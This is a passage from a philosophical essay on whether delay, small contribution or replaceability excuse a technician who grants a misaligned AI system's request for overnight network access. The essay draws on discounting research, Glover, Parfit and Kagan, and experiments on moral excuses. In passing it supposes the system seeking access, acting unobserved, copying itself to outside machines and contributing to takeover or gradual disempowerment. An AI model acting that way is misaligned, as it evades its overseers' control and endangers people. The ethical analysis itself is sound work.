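Taken at face value, the ten-year answer means that the typical respondent would treat the technician's 8,200 expected deaths, if they were ten years away, like about 2,700 today. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2003 Shane Frederick asked 401 people to weigh present lives against future ones. According to *How to measure time preferences*, he compared seven methods, and people discounted less when they had to supply a number that made two programmes equally good than when they chose between two programmes. With many of his methods, they showed no preference for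 the present generation.

Questions about money produce equally erratic answers. People asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today gave a median of $10,000, which makes a future dollar worth a hundredth of a present one. When asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, they said $50, which makes it worth half. In another experiment that Frederick and his co-authors describe, students who saw only one of two restaurant vouchers offered about the same for one valid immediately as for one valid only in six months, but students who had to put a price on the delay itself cared about it a good deal.

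The technician has only one harm to judge, so she may hardly discount it for time until she looks for a reason to grant the request. "It's years away" then draws her attention to the delay.

### Picturing a distant harm

The economist Arthur Pigou thought that people undervalue the future because their "telescopic faculty is defective", so that later pleasures look smaller than they are. Construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed from the late 1990s, is more specific. According to the theory, people think about an event more abstractly when it is far away in time or space, when it is unlikely, or when it concerns people unlike themselves. A wedding guest thinks about love and celebration a year ahead, and about what to wear the day before. A takeover is distant in most of these ways, so if the theory is right, the technician will picture it as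 a vague misfortune for "humanity".

In one of the studies that launched the theory, people read a list of everyday actions and chose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door could be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. People who imagined doing these things next year chose the more abstract description more often than those who imagined doing them tomorrow, by 0.92 standard deviations. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the study with 2,941 people and found a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. On average, people chose the abstract description for 9.4 of 19 actions when they imagined next year and for 9.1 when they imagined tomorrow. A separate experiment with 2,936 people found no detectable difference between events with a 95 percent chance of happening and events with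 a 5 percent chance.

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports an even worse record, with 19 of 20 published studies failing to replicate in larger samples. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply to Calderon and her colleagues, attributes their result to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak manipulations. It also presents a reanalysis and a new study that both show an effect of time. Such faults could shrink a real effect, but they would have to explain a drop of more than 90 percent, and the audit's failed replications would need a separate explanation.

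Even a large effect would leave a gap in the argument, because thinking about something more abstractly doesn't necessarily mean caring less about it. For example, if a person thinks of a door as something that keeps her family safe, rather than as a lock and a key, that doesn't make her care less about it.

### Counting the same doubt twice

Cropper and her co-authors ran one survey with delays of 25 and 50 years, and asked everyone who had consistently chosen to save lives now why they had done so. About 32 percent said one should live day by day, 31 percent expected technology to provide ways to save people in the future, and 15 percent said the future is uncertain.

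Only the people who wanted to live day by day came close to caring less about a death because it would happen later. Those who mentioned technology thought that someone else would prevent the deaths, and those who mentioned uncertainty doubted that events would turn out as described. Both are beliefs about what will happen, so they belong in the estimate of how probable the harm is. The question stated the number of lives as a fact, but many people evidently didn't accept it.

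The same difficulty affects research on money. In one experiment, people imagined arriving to collect their earnings from a "financially solid" institute that was temporarily short of funds, and then said how much more they would want if it paid them later. They may have demanded extra for the risk of never being paid. In another, 82 percent of people preferred 100 florins now to 110 in a month. When both payments became a 50 percent chance, only 39 percent preferred the earlier one, perhaps because it was no longer certain. Frederick and his co-authors suspect that many measured discount rates would fall sharply, possibly to zero, if researchers could remove influences like these.

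Discounting for time is easy to confuse with discounting for probability because both can produce the same weights. If there is a constant chance h each year that somebody removes a danger, the chance that it is still there after t years is (1 − h)^t. With h at 3 percent, this is 0.74 after ten years, the same as the exponential weight with r at 3 percent. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a hyperbolic curve can arise in this way too. Suppose a person doesn't know the yearly rate at which dangers disappear, and her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low rates likelier than high ones. The chance that the danger survives for t years is then exactly 1/(1 + kt). The longer it has lasted, the more she suspects that it is a persistent one, so her estimate of the yearly chance that it will disappear falls. Someone who seems to be discounting for time may therefore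 only be estimating probabilities.

The technician can reasonably discount a delayed harm for the chance that someone will prevent it, provided she does so only once. Suppose her favour has a two-in-a-million chance of setting a takeover in motion, the takeover would need ten years, and there is an even chance that somebody would stop it in that time. The added risk Δp is then one in a million, and the favour adds 8,200 expected deaths. If she then halves this to 4,100 because "it's ten years off, and someone will have fixed it by then", she counts the chance of prevention twice.

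She may also overestimate the chance of rescue. Cropper's respondents were thinking of pollution, which better medicine could make less deadly. Progress in AI might produce better safeguards, but it would also produce more capable systems for those safeguards to contain. Earlier AI might also prevent deaths from ageing and disease, but that is a possible benefit to weigh against the risk, not a reason to give later deaths less weight.

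### Does lateness matter in itself?

Once she has put her doubts into the probability, the only reason left to discount the harm further is that it comes later. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on weak imagination. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that it has absurd results. They asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted a second dessert. At a discount rate of only 1.2 percent a year, a single death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh the deaths of everyone alive now. Hardly anyone believes that a person's death matters less because it comes two thousand years after another person's.

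John Broome, who has worked in both economics and philosophy, observed that economists typically discount goods that people buy and sell, while philosophers have in mind discounting people's well-being. A government that can invest money at 3 percent needs to set aside only about $74 today for a $100 expense in ten years, so it makes sense to count that expense for less. But the interest rate doesn't make a death in ten years any less harmful to the person who dies.

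Discounting well-being also disadvantages young people who are already alive. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, gives an example with a discount rate of 3 percent and generations 25 years apart. Discounting at this rate gives the lifetime welfare of people aged 50 or more twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's. Most people would find that hard to accept. When Cropper and her co-authors surveyed the public, the median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving about seven 60-year-olds.

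The best defence of discounting harms because they come later is that treating all generations equally could demand too much sacrifice. If savings grow and later people count as much as present ones, each generation seems obliged to live in poverty for the sake of the next, which would then have the same obligation. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Kenneth Arrow concluded that people may give their own generation somewhat more weight, much as parents may favour their own children.

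This is a good reason to limit how much people must sacrifice, but it doesn't make a later death any less bad. It also does little to excuse the technician. Arrow permits people to keep their own resources instead of giving them to posterity, whereas she would be putting others in danger and would give up almost nothing by refusing. Many of the people a takeover would kill in ten years, perhaps including her own children, are alive now.

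Parfit himself argued that it can't be irrational for someone to care less about what happens to her in thirty years, because the person she will be then may share few of her present hopes and ideals. The technician could use this argument to give less weight to her own death, but not to anyone else's. Frederick later tested whether people who expect to change more also discount future money more, and found no relation.

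### How much delay would there be?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI systems could become capable enough to take control. Some expect systems that match people at nearly all mental work within a few years, and others don't expect them before the middle of the century. These forecasts cover only what AI could do, and a takeover might come much later or never. The table shows how many of the 8,200 expected deaths would remain after discounting for delays of different lengths. Its last row uses the value of k that fits most of Cropper's medians.

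| Method of discounting | Takeover in 2 years | In 10 years | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, r = 3% | 7,700 | 6,100 | 3,900 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 6,800 | 4,100 | 2,300 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 5,900 | 2,700 | 1,400 |

With the steepest of these curves and the longest delay, the favour still counts as much as 1,400 deaths today. To reduce it to a single death over ten years, the technician would have to discount at 146 percent a year. At that rate, she would also have to regard one death tonight as worse than two deaths a year from now. So delay alone can't make the harm negligible at any discount rate that people would defend for lives.

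If she is unsure about the date, she should average the weights rather than the dates. Suppose she thinks a takeover, if it happened, would be equally likely to come in 2 years or in 25. With k at 0.2, the average of the two weights is 0.44, whereas the weight for the average delay of 13.5 years is only 0.27. The second figure is lower because using a date in the middle leaves out the large weight that an early takeover would have.

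A long forecast could help her more by lowering Δp. If no AI system will be capable of a takeover for 25 years, the one she is using can't take over tonight, and a few hours of network access may stop mattering long before one can. But the access could still matter if the system used it to copy itself to outside machines or to influence later systems, and Δp depends partly on how likely that is. Someone who believes the long forecasts has a good reason to put Δp below one in a million, but she can't then use the same forecasts to discount the deaths again.

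### A loss of control without a date

All these calculations assume that a takeover happens at a particular time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could instead lose control gradually. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. That dependence weakens if AI systems replace people in more and more of these roles. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people, because each firm or government has its own reasons to use AI, and those that hold back lose out to competitors.

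People might not notice for a long time that they are losing influence to AI. Kulveit and his co-authors describe an economy that booms and keeps people rich in absolute terms while their share of wealth and their say in decisions shrink towards nothing. In a harsher version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food. A slow process would leave time to correct it, but they argue that the means of correction would weaken too, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This is plausible, but it depends on AI displacing people in nearly every role and on governments failing to redistribute either income or power. No one has yet observed such displacement or such a failure on that scale.

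A process like this has no obvious value for t in the discounting formulas. Suppose people begin to lose influence in 2 years, can no longer reverse the loss after 10, and begin to die from it after 40. With k at 0.1, the harm has a weight of 0.83 if t is the time until the loss begins, 0.50 if it is the time until the loss becomes irreversible, and 0.20 if it is the time until the first deaths. Someone who wants to give the harm little weight can choose the last date, even though the chance to reverse the loss would have ended 30 years earlier.

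The technician's favour is more relevant to a sudden takeover, because it gives one misaligned system a chance to act unobserved, and one night of network access would hardly change the course of an economy. But a sudden takeover could also have a long hidden stage. If the system copied itself elsewhere that night and then waited ten years, the deaths would be ten years away, but the last chance to prevent them might be when the permission was due to expire.

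## Whether one contributor makes a difference

Even after settling on a probability and a date, the technician may feel that the outcome doesn't depend on her. She could mean that her part is too small to matter, because a few hours of network access are little compared with everything else a takeover would need. Or she could mean that refusing is pointless, because someone else would grant the request. The philosopher Jonathan Glover criticised both excuses in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). People easily confuse the two excuses, but the size of a person's part doesn't determine how easily she can be replaced.

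### Bandits and torturers

Some people who call their part too small are comparing it with the wrong thing. *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College handout on Glover's paper, explains what he called size illusions. A donor sees that her money won't end a famine and wrongly concludes that it won't matter to anybody, though it might save someone's life. The technician is under the same illusion if she compares her one in a million only with the whole risk of a takeover.

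Glover also considered harms that nobody can notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's plate of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have scruples about doing harm, so each takes one bean from every plate instead, because the pleasure of eating a single bean is too slight to notice. The villagers go as hungry as they did the week before, but in the English text, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

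Under Glover's principle of divisibility, when a harm comes in degrees, an act whose effect is too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm rather than as zero. In his example, each bandit takes a hundredth of each of a hundred lunches, so he does as much harm as if he had taken one whole lunch.

Derek Parfit described a crueler case in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method and, in the passage that the New Statesman quotes, each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anybody's pain perceptibly worse.

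Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" go wrong by asking only whether their own act harms anyone. An act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. He also held that a harm can be real without being perceptible.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) finds problems with both ideas. Saying that a group ought to act differently doesn't tell a member what to do when her own duties conflict with that. Crediting each member with an equal share of the result also fails. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each is credited with five lives, so the unneeded fifth person could justify joining the other four instead of saving somebody else who will otherwise die. Parfit himself gave examples like this. As for imperceptible harms, Kagan finds it hard to believe that a pain can get worse without feeling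 any worse.

The technician needn't have a view about imperceptible pain, because a takeover that killed people would hardly escape notice.

### Harms that come in steps

Kagan's own solution is to look more carefully at what each act might do. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers make no difference to how many chickens suffer on farms. But a customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference between one more crate and none, so her purchase adds one chicken on average. The size of the step doesn't matter. If every hundredth act triggers a hundred units of harm, each act has a one in a hundred chance of triggering all of them, and

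1/100 × 100 = 1

Kagan shows that a customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, whether or not they were the 25th to buy. If exactly 50 people buy chickens, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by staying away. If 67 do, none of them could have, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates.

A sum shows why this reasoning is so appealing. Let H(k) be the harm when k people act. The harm that n people do together is then

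H(n) − H(0) = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(n) − H(n−1)]

Each bracket is the difference one more person makes. If every bracket were zero, the total would be zero, so people can't cause a harm together unless somebody's act makes a difference. The average bracket is the total divided by n. Someone with no idea which bracket describes her act should expect it to do the average amount of harm.

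### Slack

However, people often have some idea of how close a threshold is. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, 5,000 more than usual. But a customer who knows Richard's sales record knows that her purchase almost certainly won't push sales past 18,000.

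If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that Richard sells exactly 18,000 shirts to other people is about one in 80 billion. One more purchase then adds about 0.00000006 shirts on average, rather than one.

Budolfson thinks the slack in real supply chains can absorb one customer's choice before it reaches a farm. He says shops and wholesalers throw some meat away or sell it for dog food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by looking at land and feed. Kagan had already agreed that his buying a chicken would add no suffering if he knew from reliable informants that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day. He and Budolfson disagree about how often buyers have information like this, and Budolfson thinks they usually do.

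His T-shirt example refutes the idea that an act must do the average amount of harm in expectation. But very low figures like Richard's hold only if we are sure of the facts. If there is a 1 percent chance that the bell curve is wrong and sales could be anything from 10,000 to 30,000, one purchase adds about 0.0025 shirts in expectation. That is still small, but it is some 40,000 times the earlier figure.

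Slack can also make an act matter more than average. For example, a customer who knew that Richard had sold exactly 18,000 shirts would add 5,000 by buying one more.

The technician's company may also have slack. If the system can't use network access without a stolen password, and it has no password, the favour does very little tonight. But a system capable of planning a takeover would tend to ask for whatever it still lacked, whereas Richard's customer wants a T-shirt regardless of how many Richard has sold. The system's request is therefore weak evidence that the access matters. The technician's estimate of Δp should reflect any slack. If she has good reason to lower it from one in a million to one in a trillion, the expected deaths fall from 8,200 to 0.0082, and her contribution is indeed small.

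### Harms without a step

Kagan's calculation works only if some single increase makes a difference, and no single increase seems to make a difference to the torturers' victims. Kagan replies that at least one must. If a victim is asked at every setting whether he is in pain, he answers no at setting 0. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, he would have to keep answering no up to setting 1,000, where he is in agony. So at least one setting must feel different from the one before it.

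In a reply to Kagan the same year, Julia Nefsky objected that some harms have no such step. Someone who removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time will eventually have no heap, but it seems absurd to say that removing one particular grain made the difference. Pain could be vague in the same way. The victim's answer has to change at some setting because he can only say yes or no, but that setting needn't feel any worse than the one before it. In the sum above, H may not have an exact value at each setting, in which case there are no exact differences to add up.

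Philosophers still disagree about whether one contributor makes a difference. *What Is the Point of Helping?* holds that Nefsky's reply defeated Kagan's approach. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan, arguing that cases where no single act seems to make a difference are always misdescribed. It claims that either many acts each do a very small amount of harm or a few acts trigger a lot of it, and that the expected harm is much the same either way. That seems right for most physical harms, such as illness from pollution. It is less convincing for pain, where all that matters is how it feels.

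Nefsky's objection has little force against a sudden takeover, which either happens or doesn't. The technician's situation is less like the butcher's shop than like another kind of case Kagan mentions in passing, where each person has her own fixed chance of triggering the harm whatever everybody else does. If a takeover attempt could succeed on the night she extends the permission, other people's favours needn't bring it close to a threshold first. A gradual loss of control, however, might have no definite moment at which people lose it, and someone who contributes to that could appeal to Nefsky.

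### Someone else would do it

Glover's example of the other excuse is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or an overseer of the gas chamber at Belsen could have said the same. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it surprisingly hard to answer.

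Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. The philosopher David Lyons argued that a fair description of the act has to include everything that affects its results. By that standard, the act here is taking such a job when an equally good biologist would otherwise take it, and if every biologist did that, nothing would change.

A simple formula shows how much the excuse is worth:

added risk = e × (1 − q)

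Here e is the effect the act would have if nobody else could do it, and q is the chance that someone else would do it instead. If e is one in a million and a takeover would kill everyone, the results are as follows.

| Chance that another would do it | Added risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| 99.9% | 1 in a billion | 8.2 |

If the technician is 90 percent sure that someone else would take her place, she still adds a tenth of the expected harm. She adds less than one expected death only if she is more than about 99.988 percent sure.

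The formula assumes that the replacement would do exactly as much harm. If he would do a different amount, e′, the added risk is e − q × e′. A colleague who was certain to grant the request but would cut off access after half the time might do only half the harm, and the technician would then still add about 4,100 expected deaths. The replacement could also do more harm. Glover imagines the scientist taking the job and working as slowly as he can without losing it, so that the research progresses more slowly than it would under somebody keener. Glover doubts that this would go well, because a person who has to deceive his colleagues every day may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

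The formula also does not cover people who act in addition to her rather than in her place. If a thousand technicians elsewhere are granting similar favours, and each favour adds its own risk, hers adds to the total. The fact that everyone is doing it is then no reason to think that her refusal would achieve nothing.

### Eight people and eight mice

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested what people do when they can assume that someone else will cause the harm anyway. An act is pivotal if the outcome would not have happened without it. In Bonn, 124 people, mostly students, each decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. They had watched a video of mice dying this way. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others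 chose. Everyone who chose to kill got €10, and eight mice died if anyone in the group made that choice. The animals were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.

Among people deciding alone, 46.0 percent chose to kill, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups. Every mouse in the group condition died, almost entirely because one person's choice was enough to kill all of a group's mice. Even if people in groups had chosen to kill only as often as people on their own, all eight would have spared the mice in fewer than 1 percent of groups. The effect on behaviour is the rise of about 13 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant. Falk and colleagues found a larger effect when they repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for oneself and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer.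 In that version, 39.7 percent of people deciding alone kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent in groups, where one selfish choice cancelled the donations of all eight.

Participants in the mouse groups also estimated the chance that the other seven had all chosen to spare the mice, in which case their own choice would decide the outcome. Those who gave lower estimates killed more often. Most estimates were far too high. About three quarters of participants put the chance above 3.5 percent, but since only 41.4 percent of people spared the mice, seven others chosen at random would all do so about 0.2 percent of the time. More participants might have killed if they had known how rarely their choice was decisive. In the charity experiment, people who learned their group's result made the selfish choice 12.5 percentage points more often in a second round, while those deciding alone hardly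 changed.

It is less certain that low estimates caused people to kill. Participants gave their estimates just after choosing, and someone who has taken the money may expect or hope that others did too. To check for this, Falk and his co-authors asked 87 outsiders to estimate the chance of being pivotal in the charity experiment, and their average was close to the participants'. This is evidence against a general bias, but individuals could still have assumed that others chose as they did. The rise in selfish choices in the second round is better evidence that beliefs matter.

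Of those who were sure they weren't pivotal, 17.9 percent gave up the €10 anyway, so some people weren't looking for an excuse. Making people pivotal reduces the harm they do but doesn't eliminate it, since nearly half of those deciding alone still killed a mouse.

In another version of the charity experiment, the eight people chose one after another and could see whether somebody had already cancelled the donation. Of the 153 who saw that it had been cancelled, only eight still gave up their €10. In the first round, 43.3 percent of those who chose first kept the money, much like people deciding alone. Of the 17 who gave it up, 15 then saw someone later in the line cancel the donation. In the second round, 76.7 percent of the people who had chosen first kept the money.

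Falk and his co-authors also used their estimates to predict behaviour in smaller groups. In groups of eight, they expect nearly everyone who judges by consequences to kill. In groups of three, they predict that only 14 percent would kill if people trust one another, but 66 or even 86 percent would if they don't. No one has run that experiment, and the prediction depends on several assumptions, but it suggests that a few people with access to a dangerous system might behave either very well or very badly.

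### Replaceable and still wrong?

If someone else is certain to do the same thing at the same time with the same result, the technician adds no risk. The number of expected deaths then gives her no reason to refuse, so any objection to what she does must rest on other grounds.

Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of Enron who went to prison for his part in its fraud, said the company would have found another executive if he had refused. He added that this no more excused him than it would excuse a murderer. The comparison is persuasive because a murder violates the victim's rights even if someone else would have committed it. Budolfson likewise says that joining a group assault is wrong even if it makes no difference to the outcome. But it is less clear that imposing a one-in-a-million risk violates anyone's rights, so the analogy with murder doesn't settle the technician's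 case.

Alternatively, she may share responsibility because she takes part. Katz argues that a consumer's purchase can contribute causally to a wrong that would have happened without it, and that this is enough to make the buyer complicit. If ten people push a car off a cliff when six would have been enough, all ten pushed it. Katz acknowledges that this leaves open why someone should avoid an extremely small contribution. Pomona College also notes that Glover discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's idea that lies may rule the world, but not through him. The principle makes sense as a view about integrity, but a person who follows it may avoid taking part in a wrong without protecting anyone.

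On the other side, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is determined to bring about a harm whatever one person does, they are at fault. This is reasonable, but the excuse depends on what the others would do. Suppose the system can ask three technicians in turn, and all three care only about expected deaths. The last has no replacement, so she refuses. The second foresees this and refuses too, and so does the first. The first technician can call herself replaceable only if she expects one of the others to do what she would think wrong in their position.

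If two technicians press the button at the same moment and one press is enough, each can truthfully say that hers added no risk, given the other's. Yet together they have added a risk of one in a million. Parfit's advice to consider what a set of acts does is most useful in cases like this, because it implies that the two acted wrongly together even though neither press is wrong under the formula.

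Certainty that the harm will happen anyway is also rarer than it looks, because refusing can change what other people do. Glover observes that a scientist who turns down weapons work on principle can make it a little less respectable, and can criticise those who accept it without seeming a hypocrite. He warns of spirals, in which each person who gives up on something makes the next more likely to do the same, as happens when people lose confidence in a currency. If the technician reports the request as well as refusing it, the colleague who would have granted it may never get the chance. Glover admits that such side effects won't always be enough, and that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might do more good than harm by taking the job.

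### When a share is negligible

Being one of many contributors doesn't make a person's share of the harm negligible when everyone alive is at risk. Suppose a hundred million people rate an AI system's answers, knowing that it is misaligned, and their ratings together add 1 percent to the risk of a takeover. Divided equally, each person adds one in ten billion to the risk, which amounts to 0.82 expected deaths if a takeover would kill all 8.2 billion people.

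A rater's share of the harm is negligible if her rating would make no difference to the training. The company may collect more ratings than it can use, or replace any that are missing. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that her refusal would leave it short, her rating adds less than a millionth of an expected death, and she is right to say that her part doesn't matter. But she should be able to explain how she knows about the surplus, because her argument depends on it.

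A person with rare access is in a very different position. The table is based on the assumption that each of the other people who could extend the technician's permission has an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing to do so.

| Other people who could grant the request | Chance that at least one would | Expected deaths she adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8,200 |
| 2 | 19% | 6,600 |
| 10 | 65% | 2,900 |
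| 50 | 99.5% | 42 |

Even the last row probably overstates how replaceable she is. People in one company hear the same warnings and follow the same rules, so they may all refuse together. If there is a 1 percent chance of that, she adds at least 82 expected deaths by going ahead, no matter how many colleagues have access. On the night shift, she may also be the only person who can act before midnight, so if she refuses, no one will do it that night.

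A company can make the replacement excuse harder to use by requiring two named people to approve such a request. In the mouse experiment, one willing person was enough to cause the harm, but under this rule either approver can prevent it by refusing, as long as nobody can replace that person with a more willing colleague. The rule can also create a new excuse, since each approver may give the request little thought and rely on the other to refuse it.

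## Smallness and uncertainty as excuses

If the technician misjudges the total harm or a small chance of harm, the mistake is convenient for her, because she doesn't have to refuse a request over a harm she considers negligible. Asking for her reasons won't show whether she reached that view honestly, since she would probably give the same ones either way.

A better test is to remove any personal gain, which should reduce an excuse but leave an honest error about the same size. By this test, ignoring the number of victims is largely an error, because the Munich students did it just as much when they earned nothing. The test gives a different result for uncertainty.

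### Choosing not to find out

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had people choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. One gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and the other gave each of them $5. Of 19 people who saw these amounts, 26 percent took the $6. For other choosers, the researchers hid what the stranger would get. Taking the $6 might leave the stranger with $1, or it might be better for both of them. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button. Among the 16 people for whom taking the $6 did mean leaving the stranger with $1, 63 percent took it. Half of the 16 hadn't clicked, and all of those took the $6.

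Someone who hasn't looked can defend taking the $6. As far as she knows, both options are equally likely to cost the stranger $4, so she may as well have the extra dollar. Not looking is harder to defend, since she could have learned how to avoid the harm with a free click.

Thirty-five people is a small sample, but later studies found the same effect. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, so people weren't just hiding their choices from the researchers. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated the experiment with 213 students and replaced the stranger with a children's hospital. The share of students who chose selfishly rose from 17 percent when they saw the amounts to 55 percent when they could avoid seeing them. Medical Xpress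 (2023) reports that in a meta-analysis of such experiments, people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when told the consequences than when allowed to remain ignorant.

Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that 1,492 of 3,332 people in 14 studies, or 45 percent, didn't look. The share ranged from 16 to 73 percent, and some of these people were probably inattentive rather than evasive. Far fewer stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to look, and a few studies, including some in Norway, found no effect of ignorance. But Grossman and Hua also report that people readily look when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice, which inattention doesn't explain.

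*Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) had 100 students divide money with a charity, both when the amounts were shown and when they were hidden unless the student chose to see them. Forty-four percent took the selfish option even when the amounts were shown. Another 20 percent chose the fair option when the amounts were shown, but left them hidden when they could and took the option that paid them more. That 20 percent is a better estimate of how many people use ignorance as an excuse.

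The technician knows the system is misaligned but may not know which machines the permission lets it reach. She could ask a security colleague before midnight. If she doesn't, but would have asked if she had no stake in the answer, she is doing what those 20 students did. Her deadline may make this more likely, since Grossman and Hua report that people choose ignorance more often under time pressure.

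### Sharing the blame

Dana and his co-authors also tested whether people use a shared decision as an excuse. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes the experiment, in which Alice and Bob each choose between two options. One gives them $6 each and a third person, Cindy, $1, and the other gives everyone $5. Cindy gets the $1 only if both Alice and Bob make the selfish choice. People who shared the decision this way were much more likely to choose selfishly than people who decided alone.

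Alice's selfish choice does less harm on average now that Bob may prevent it, as she might point out, but it also gains her less. If Bob chooses selfishly with probability q, her selfish choice costs Cindy $4 × q on average and gains Alice $1 × q, so the ratio is still four to one. Bob would gain a dollar as well, which counts slightly in favour of the selfish choice, but Cindy would still lose twice as much as the two of them gained. Someone who thought this trade unfair when deciding alone has little reason to accept it here, unless she was mainly concerned about being the one to blame.

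### The same risk, with and without a stake

Exley's main experiment comes closest to the technician's thought that probably nothing will happen. She first measured how much each student cared about the American Red Cross by offering choices between $10 for the student and a donation that rose in steps to $30. If a student switched to the donation at $16, the median, Exley treated $16 for the Red Cross as worth $10 to that student.

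She then added a 5 percent chance that the Red Cross would get nothing. This risk lowered the donation's value by 8 percent on average when students compared it with a smaller but certain donation, and by 32 percent when they compared it with money for themselves. For the student with a switching point of $16, the risky donation would be worth as much as a certain donation of about $14.70, but only as much as $6.80 for herself, down from $10. Three quarters of the 32 percent drop therefore depended on students having money to gain for themselves.

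Suspicion that the Red Cross would waste the money, or that the experimenter would cheat the charity, can't explain how students treated risks to their own earnings. They valued a 50 percent chance of $10 for themselves at about half of the $10 when the alternative was certain money for themselves, but at about 60 percent when the alternative was a certain donation. So they played down or exaggerated a risk, whichever favoured keeping the money. Exley found a similar pattern among 44 students choosing between money for themselves and money for another student.

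#### Unknown odds

The technician doesn't know her odds, which should make excuses easier. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019) tested this with 200 people near Lyon in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*. Each person chose a favourite from three charities and then took part in a version of Exley's experiment. Sometimes they knew the chance of a payment was 50 percent. At other times they knew only that it was between 25 and 75 percent, or knew nothing about it.

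The table compares these results with Exley's and with those of Ahumada and her co-authors, who also repeated Exley's experiment. It shows how much, in percentage points of the payment's value without risk, the value of an uncertain payment changed once people had to trade their own money against the charity's. If people make excuses, the figures should be negative in the first column and positive in the second. All the figures exclude people who wouldn't give up their own €10 or $10 even for the largest donation.

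| Experiment | Uncertain donation | Uncertain money for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Exley, known odds | −9.8 | +5.3 |
| Ahumada and colleagues, known odds | −4.7 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Garcia and colleagues, known odds | −2.6 (not significant) | +17.2 |
| Garcia and colleagues, unknown odds | −1.2 (not significant) | +20.7 |

Every figure is in the direction that excuses would produce, but the two later experiments support different effects. Ahumada and her co-authors confirmed that people use a charity's risk as an excuse, though the effect was less than half the original size. They did not confirm that people use their own risk in the same way. Garcia and his co-authors found roughly the opposite. The technician's case is more like the first column, because the uncertainty is about what happens to others, and the later effects in that column are small.

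In the Lyon experiment, 71 of the 178 people analysed never chose the donation, and including them raises the effect of the charity's known risk from 2.6 points to 9.2. Some of that increase is an artefact of the experiment's €30 limit on donations. Suppose someone would give up €10 only if the charity got €90. The researchers had to record €30 as enough for her. If she then put a low value on a risky €30 donation, she would seem to be using the risk as an excuse, although she would put a low value on a certain €30 too. But leaving out the most selfish people may remove those who make the most excuses, so the true effect probably lies between the two figures.

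Unknown odds did not clearly strengthen the excuse. People valued donations less when they didn't know the odds, but they did so even when their own money wasn't at stake, so the effect was mostly ordinary dislike of unknown odds. This is only weak evidence about the technician, who has far more room to choose an estimate. In Lyon, the possible chances were centred on 50 percent, and no one could shift their estimate by more than a factor of two without assuming that the charity would probably get nothing. The technician could choose one in 10,000 or one in ten billion, a millionfold difference, and still sound reasonable.

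#### Believing what suits

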